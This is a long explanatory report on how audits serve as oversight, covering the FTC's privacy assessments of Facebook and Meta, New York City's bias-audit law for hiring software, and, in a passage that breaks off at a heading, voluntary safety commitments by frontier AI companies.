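The case began with a complaint that Facebook had deceived its users. According to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook had told people they could limit who saw their information, but outside app developers could still get it. Photos and videos stayed accessible after users had deleted their accounts, and Facebook had made some private information public without asking first.

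Facebook settled under an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" and obtain an independent assessment of the programme every two years.

FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments, which they often called audits. Gray (2018) collected some of their predictions in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. Another official thought an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

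The order was weaker than this suggests. Gray, a former FTC employee, points out that it required only a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. A company can address a risk without removing it, and in court the FTC would have had to prove that Facebook's way of addressing risks was unreasonable. The assessments mattered a good deal because they were the agency's main way to learn what Facebook was doing.

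### What PwC tested

Facebook chose PwC as its assessor, according to the Daily Herald. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. An assertion is a statement by a company's management about its own programme. CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* quotes one assertion, that Facebook gave users' information to outside developers only with "the implicit or explicit consent of the individual". A control is a policy or procedure that is supposed to make an assertion true, such as privacy training for new employees.

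Facebook's managers identified the risks, wrote the assertions and designed the controls. PwC then tested the controls and gave an opinion on whether they worked. Accountants call this an attestation. The order required the assessor to explain how the controls suited Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data. PwC's answer, as Gray quotes it, mostly repeated the order's wording and added that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria". Gray also quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to watching a company clear a high-jump bar that it had designed itself.

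PwC's 2017 report, which covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was safe. But Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has testified that executives learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' data. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report through a freedom of information request, puts their number at 87 million.

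Suppose one of Facebook's controls was that every developer had to accept rules against passing on users' data. PwC could have picked a hundred developers at random, confirmed that all of them had accepted the rules, and correctly recorded that the control worked. A developer who accepted the rules and then handed the data to a consultancy would have passed the test. (This example is invented. The redactions hide most of what PwC really tested.)

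It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. If it did not, PwC's opinion depended on the candour of the company it was assessing, and its tests were not good enough to make up for the omission. If it did, PwC must have decided that the incident did not change its conclusion, which would reflect worse on PwC.

Gray calls such assessments potentially circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on that basis. This criticism is probably a little too strong in Facebook's case, since PwC said it tested the controls. But she also warns that auditors can mean very little by testing. An "inquiry" might involve asking employees whether the assertions are true. Another expert she quotes distinguishes between checking that a company has a strong password policy and trying to set up an account with a weak password. Google's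 assessment under its own order covered just seven points, including that it had a written privacy programme and employees who worked on it.

Gray worked from redacted documents and described her paper as a work in progress, but others drew the same distinction between audits and assessments. An audit uses criteria fixed in advance, while these assessments used a standard set by the company, and PwC appeared to concede this to The New York Times, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

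The American accountants' institute had published better criteria in a detailed set of privacy principles. Facebook claimed to use these as a benchmark, but Gray could not find them reflected in its assertions. She also found no sign that Facebook had mapped where users' data went inside and outside the company. Such maps are usually central to a privacy audit, and they seem especially relevant here because a company without one will struggle to notice when data goes where it shouldn't.

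The FTC followed up on the reports. In 2015 it asked for PwC to "verify in detail" how its assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", on the understanding that Facebook would forward it. The reply explained that PwC had left out businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. PwC offered to speak to the FTC directly, but when the agency asked about acquisitions again in 2017, PwC again wrote to Facebook, this time mainly to confirm that Facebook's description of the process matched PwC's report.

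The FTC might have had grounds to demand more, because the auditing profession's rules do not allow criteria that omit something important enough to change the conclusion. Gray argues that the agency could have sent the assessments back as inadequate. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, blamed a lack of money, telling reporters that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

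### PwC's last report and the 2019 settlement

The FTC reopened its case against Facebook in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica transfer became public. PwC was then partway through its next assessment, which ran to February 2019 and had a very different result from the earlier ones. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC could not complete the work, but that PwC wrote that it would have found the controls not effective enough if it had. Facebook had not properly authorised the developers building products on its platform, had mismanaged privacy training, had failed to vet new products properly, and lacked an adequate procedure for handling incidents such as the misuse of data by outsiders.

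This complicates the explanation for the 2017 report. PwC was still assessing Facebook under the 2012 order, but it now criticised both the design of a control and how well it worked. An assessor in PwC's position could apparently find serious faults. The main difference from 2017 was that the FTC, Congress and the press were all examining the same programme, and another favourable report would have been very embarrassing. The choice of criteria made the problem easy for PwC to miss in 2017, but PwC might still have been able to find it.

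Facebook agreed to a new settlement in July 2019. The government alleged that the company had violated the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data and about what developers could see, and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The government also accused Facebook of collecting phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it used them for advertising. Facebook paid a record $5 billion penalty, though its revenue was $16.9 billion in the second quarter of that year. The two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did not go far enough. Other critics complained that it would create a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model.

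The new order took effect in April 2020 and lasts for 20 years. It requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch, and to document how it decided to reduce them. The company must also report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users. Zuckerberg has to certify compliance personally every quarter, and a committee of independent board members oversees the programme.

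The order also changed how the assessor works. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must collect its own evidence and run its own tests, and may not base its conclusions mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it. These changes correspond closely to what had gone wrong before 2018, but Facebook still proposes and pays its own assessor.

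### Protiviti's first report

Facebook proposed Protiviti, a consulting firm, to assess its privacy programme, and the FTC's staff and the Department of Justice approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered the programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021, and was more than 230 pages long, compared with 54 for PwC's 2017 report. Swift (2021) obtained the executive summary for *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti stated that it had not relied on management's assertions and had based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body.

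It found that the programme was "appropriately comprehensive" in scope and that its main foundations were in place, though they varied in maturity and completeness. It also found "gaps and weaknesses" which showed that "substantial additional work is required". One was that Facebook had not yet fully established independent privacy standards and oversight.

In its covering letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) said the report confirmed that the order had been a "watershed moment" for the company, which had chosen to rebuild its programme from scratch. Later in the letter, it acknowledged the gaps and promised to give its privacy organisation a stronger oversight role and to develop a company-wide "mindset" that "prioritizes rigorous compliance documentation". Better records would help an assessor, but organisations also tend to produce them when auditing becomes a ritual. Facebook's public statement,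 *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), described the report as an objective view of the programme and said that it recognised the company's cooperation.

Protiviti found that Facebook had set up processes to get users' consent before creating face recognition templates of them, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Facebook had also created procedures to stop it from targeting advertising with phone numbers that people gave for security. The government's 2019 complaint had covered both issues, so this is reasonable evidence that the second order changed specific practices.

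Outsiders can't judge how serious the remaining gaps were, because the public version of the report leaves them out. Swift attributes the heavy redactions to a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, under which the FTC must accept Facebook's view of what is confidential unless it can show that Facebook does not keep the information confidential. The assessor may therefore have become much more rigorous without users becoming much better informed.

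### The FTC's 2023 claim

The FTC read the same report far less favourably than Facebook did. In May 2023 the agency said it had reason to believe that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme, and that the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones presented "substantial risks to the public". It considered the problems with outside developers particularly significant because they were in the areas that had led to the previous case. The published order lists the gaps under headings such as risk assessment, incident management and employee training, but nearly all the details are blacked out.

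The FTC also accused Meta of two misrepresentations. Facebook had said in 2018 that apps would stop receiving a person's data if that person had not used them for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, was supposed to connect them only with contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

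Meta responded by accusing the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, of antagonising American business, and said it had spent "vast resources" on an "industry-leading privacy program" (Insurance Journal, 2023). (In July 2017, less than a year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook had also told the FTC that its programme was industry leading.) In its formal reply, Meta said that it had disclosed the coding errors itself.

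The FTC's evidence against the new programme is weaker than it first appears. The Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019 and the sharing with unused apps in June 2020, but the new programme did not have to be in place until October 2020. Facebook may have broken earlier promises in both cases, but neither shows that the new reviews failed. The evidence for that is Protiviti's report, which covered the first six months of a 20-year programme and was almost two years old when the FTC cited it. An assessor would probably find gaps in any programme that new. However, the FTC's commissioners could read parts of the report that the public cannot.

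The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The ban on releases would have given the assessor a great deal of power by Biddle and colleagues' test, since Meta's main business would have depended on the assessor's approval. It would also have made an honest report of a gap very expensive for Meta, the assessor's client.

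Meta went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order. In March 2024 it failed to get an injunction on constitutional grounds, and the appeals court wrote that none of its five challenges was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024). The FTC concluded in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) that it had the authority to modify such orders. Meta had also argued that the agency could not reopen the settlement without the court that approved it. A district judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction over that question, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

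In 2026 Meta and the US government were still disputing who had the right to change the settlement. In April the government asked the district court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to block the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). In November, three and a half years after the FTC proposed its changes, a lawyer for Meta told the judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, Law360 reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

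A state court moved faster on a different question, whether Meta's statements were true. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The lies concerned data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the outside investigation of app developers that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The following month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest penalty to come out of the scandal, as The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reported. This is five times the federal penalty. A verdict on Meta's statements provides little evidence of how well its current privacy programme works, but it does show that a court can hold a company to what it tells the public without first deciding whether its internal controls are adequate.

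### Automated risk reviews

Until 2025, human reviewers carried out nearly all of Meta's privacy and "integrity" reviews (the latter cover matters such as violent content and falsehoods), and a product or update could not reach billions of users without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an article for the US public radio network NPR, cited internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

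Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. People still review some projects, including ones that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback.

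Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions on projects that people had not assessed. The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This doesn't flatly contradict its defence, because even a change to a teenager's account settings can be trivial, but the defence depends largely on how Meta tells low-risk decisions from high-risk ones. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's Irish headquarters, which might shield European users from some of the changes.

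Some former employees were worried about automating the reviews. Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, the year Meta closed that team, said most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and are not primarily evaluated on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises", though he agreed that automation could streamline the reviews up to a point. A former executive, who asked not to be named, expected products to launch faster with less scrutiny, which would create higher risks. Katie Harbath, who had spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more positive and thought automation could cut duplicated work if people kept a check on it.

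There is a reasonable case for some automation. The 2020 order requires a review of every new or modified product, and many modifications are probably too small to need a meeting. Reviewers who spend less time on these could spend more on the difficult ones. Protiviti also seems to have encouraged Facebook to automate. It wrote in 2021 that product teams handle the daily controls in nearly all effective privacy programmes, and it urged the company to speed up work in an area that Swift took to be AI and other automation. Michel Protti, the executive who sent that report to the FTC, announced the new process to staff in 2025 as "empowering product teams". But Protiviti also wanted stronger independent oversight, and letting product teams decide whether to involve a reviewer seems to provide less of it.

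The system also assesses the product as the team describes it in the questionnaire, much as PwC's reports assessed the programme as Facebook's managers described it. If nobody on the team has thought of a risk, the description will leave it out, and the instant decision can be sensible given that description but still miss the harm.

Messenger Kids was designed to stop children from talking to anyone a parent had not approved, so its developers, if asked whether this could happen, would presumably have said no. An automated system would have accepted that answer. A human reviewer might well have accepted it too, since the fault was in the code and only a test of the app would have revealed it. However, an experienced reviewer might have asked what happens when somebody adds a third person to a call, which was one of the ways the safeguard failed.

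Meta's audits of its automated decisions could show how often this happens. The most useful figures would be how many instant decisions its auditors reverse, how many of those concern children or sensitive data, and how often product teams ask for a human reviewer when they don't have to.

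## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers that use hiring software to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The city specifies statistics that every audit must include, whereas Facebook chose the criteria PwC used to test its privacy programme, and the public saw only redacted versions of PwC's reports. But New York employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and no audit result counts as failing. Researchers have found few published audits, and many of those lack so much data that they can't show whether a tool treats groups equally.

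### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law covers them only when they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

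The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets this condition if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two employers use the same software to score CVs, the law covers its use by an employer that interviews whoever scores highest, but not by one that gives the score the same weight as a work sample and a reference.

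An employer that uses a covered tool needs an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The auditor cannot have helped to build or distribute the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer has to post a summary of the latest audit on its website, along with the date it started using the tool. It also has to notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

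The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each missing notice is a separate violation.

All of these penalties are for failing to audit, publish or notify. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can keep using a tool however badly one group does in the audit. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women get high scores only a third as often as the groups that do best. An employer with these results would only have to publish them. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists missing audits, summaries and notices as things to report, but not bias itself. Applicants who believe a tool discriminated against them have to use other laws, which Local Law 144 leaves in place.

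### Impact ratios and missing applicants

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who advance divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

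Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. They don't have to consider age, disability or pregnancy, and they can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. This is a rule of thumb, so a procedure can be legal at 0.79 or illegally discriminatory at 0.81. Local Law 144 does not use the rule, but most people who read the audits apply it.

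Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.84, which is above four-fifths. Another 30 people apply without stating their sex. The audit has to report their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 30 are women and none of them advance, the true ratio is about 0.65.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
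|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women, as recorded | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Women, including the 30 | 130 | 42 | 32% | 0.65 |

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, use the same reasoning to bound published ratios. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). They divide both limits by the highest recorded selection rate of any group, which gives a range from 0.65 to 1.11 in the example, so the women might have done much worse than the men or slightly better.

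The missing records might also make no difference. If the 30 were 15 men and 15 women, and none of them advanced, the ratio would still be 0.84. But a reader of the audit cannot tell which of these happened.

### Lobbying over the law's scope

The phrase "substantially assist" gives employers a way to avoid the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments from January 2023, the last round before DCWP finished its rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally considered the law too broad. Civil society groups expected companies to evade it, and often asked DCWP to remove the phrase because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The phrase stayed, as industry commenters had wanted.

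Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

Industry did not get everything it asked for. One platform wanted companies' internal teams to do the audits, and a vendor objected to giving applicants ten days' notice, but the final rule requires both an independent auditor and the notice. DCWP also broadened its definition of machine learning in the final version. The phrase "substantially assist" was already in the law the Council passed, so DCWP could define it but probably could not delete it.

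Still, the definition DCWP chose is narrow. Groves and colleagues think it excludes many, and perhaps most, of the hiring tools on the market. (Some of them had submitted comments on the civil society side, and nobody has a reliable count of the tools that employers use.)

### Looking for audits as a job seeker

The law relies on public disclosure to make hiring fairer. Job seekers are supposed to read the notices and audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose less biased ones. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find these documents.

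In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and profiles on job sites. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the study had missed anything.

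Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation that has published nothing is breaking the law or is exempt from it. They give seven possible reasons for an employer's silence. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen to keep its audit private. It may also send its notices by email or post, or have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these reasons are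 lawful, and a job seeker cannot tell which one applies.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well be right, but an outsider can't check how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is the clearest example in these studies of a decision that changed because of the law. The change may not have made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too and nobody has to audit them.

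Even the published documents were hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

### The legal risk of publishing

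An employer that publishes a bad result may help someone sue it. The law requires employers to publish the same figures a lawyer would calculate to argue that a hiring procedure discriminates, and it gives them no protection from federal regulators or private lawsuits. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case can cost much more. An employer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that breaking the city's law is safer than obeying it, especially if the city rarely checks.

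Some evidence suggests that employers have reasoned this way. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial reason to say that tools need auditing, but much less reason to invent stories about clients who break the law. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to them and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

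Law firms' advice to employers also reflects this risk. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that companies consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Privilege generally lets a client keep legal advice confidential, so the company could find and fix a problem without creating a public record. This is sensible for the company, but almost the opposite of what the law was meant to encourage.

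A law can make testing less risky for employers. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to notify people about hiring tools but does not require bias audits. Courts can consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers still have a reason to test their tools.

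### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits (one report can cover several tools or jobs). They combined the results into a single dataset. The reports came from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law.

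Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues found hardly any ratios that low, but the two studies counted different things. Each of DCWP's sample audits contains 23 ratios, so an audit can easily have one low ratio while nearly all the others are high. Gerchick and colleagues also had many more audits.

The low ratios all involved race or combinations of race and sex, rather than sex alone. Some of these groups are small, so chance matters more, and the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. In DCWP's "culture fit" example, only 12 Asian women applied, and three of them scored above the median. If six had done so, their ratio would have been 0.67 instead of 0.33.

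#### Missing data

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds wherever an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing information. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Even the lower figure makes a reassuring audit much less reassuring, though neither figure shows that any particular tool is biased.

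Employers are not entirely to blame for gaps in the demographic data, since applicants can decline to state their race or sex. Groves and colleagues report that the city does not allow auditors to fill the gaps by guessing, but some did so anyway, often by inferring race or sex from people's names. In one case, a client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half male and half female. An employer that asks its applicants, gets few answers and refuses to guess has behaved better than that client, but its published audit will be missing much of the data.

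Other employers created the problem themselves by not collecting data on ethnicity or gender. One interviewee described clients who avoided collecting it because it was sensitive, and then claimed that this made bias impossible. But a tool can favour men even when gender isn't recorded, for instance by rewarding hobbies that are more common among men.

#### Pooled data and test data

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The rules let auditors pool such data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or never used the tool.

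Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a large employer uses a tool on 900 men and 900 women and advances 450 of each. A small employer uses the same tool with a higher cut-off score on 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 men and 25 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.5. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.95, and both employers can publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted. Some results for tools from the vendor HireVue appeared identical in different employers' reports, including those of JetBlue and Pfizer. Pooling, which would be lawful, may explain this.

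The scoring rate creates a similar problem because it measures who scores in the top half of all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a large imbalance among the people it interviews but none in the top half.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is not enough historical data for a statistically meaningful audit. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores with a random number generator. When scores are random and ignore group, every group will do about equally well in a large enough sample, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Audits like these can satisfy an audit requirement while revealing almost nothing about the tool.

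Some reports also broke the rules. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the selection rate of the most selected group. The law also requires a yearly audit, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools.

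### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a narrow, weak or friendly audit as evidence that a system is acceptable. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group or how many had missing information. Another audit relied entirely on test data. It came with a dashboard that marked good results in green and worse ones in yellow or red, and all the results were green.

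One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything. The law has no pass mark, so it is a mistake to assume that these tools passed a legal test. Journalists encouraged this mistake in 2023 by reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

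Biddle and colleagues judge ethics washing by behaviour. The people who make these claims may believe them, but by that standard their sincerity matters less than the gap between what they advertise and what the audit could have detected.

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed knew about these weaknesses. The law puts its obligations on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and some auditors struggled to get it because of confidentiality agreements or vendors' reluctance to share it. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The same auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results with the stages of grief, starting with denial that they had supplied the right data.

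Auditors also disagreed about how independent they should be. Some thought they should only assess a tool, while others also advised clients on improving it or sold them broader responsible AI services. Advice might do more good than a table of ratios, but an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason not to upset that client.

Several interviewees thought the law had done some good anyway. One told clients that an audit was their "golden opportunity" to change their organisation, and another said that writing documentation for it had helped employees see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. These opinions come from people who sell such services, and Groves and colleagues have no data on whether the tools became fairer. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the published audits are a small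 selection and may be the more favourable ones.

### How the city enforced the law

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's head at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed. She described an "education-first approach" and said DCWP had not received many complaints.

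In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises the findings for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that conducts many of the bias audits. The Comptroller's staff had phoned 311, the city's hotline, and tried to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 311 sent 75% of these test calls to the wrong place instead of DCWP. It told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

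The small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying, because an applicant had to find out that an employer had used a tool, work out that the law covered it, and file a complaint with the right agency. The Comptroller found that DCWP could look for violations itself but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had believed that it could act only on complaints.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has confirmed any of the 17. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed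 to help. All 32 companies had published something, so the reviews did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations. Employers that nobody complains about would therefore remain largely unexamined.

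### Changes in 2026

After Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor, Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, became DCWP commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess how they comply with the city's consumer and worker protection rules. Levine's record is mostly in consumer protection, such as action against hidden fees and dishonest car sales, so even a tougher agency might give hiring software low priority.

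The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders the city's technology department to study how algorithms affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees, and to report its findings to the mayor and the Council. It does not change the audit requirements for private employers.

Writing for employers in August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still described stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 as a possibility. They warned against mistaking quiet enforcement for low risk, since DCWP could tighten enforcement quickly if it carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

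## Safety commitments and outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly governed themselves through voluntary safety promises. They have kept some, broken others and rewritten several. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. The evaluators see much more than the public and can publish criticism, but none is known to have the right to stop a model. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which one group of forecasters expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

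### Pledges from 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Sixteen companies had signed by the following summer.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. Fortune reported that the team had never received its share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release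 a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of about half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero.

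The scores cover only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have had excellent security for its weights, just as a New York employer without a published bias audit may be exempt from the law. The study attributes this partly to the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public. It also found that vague wording often made it unclear what a company had to do. OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team was easier to judge because it included a number.

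### Safety frameworks and their revisions

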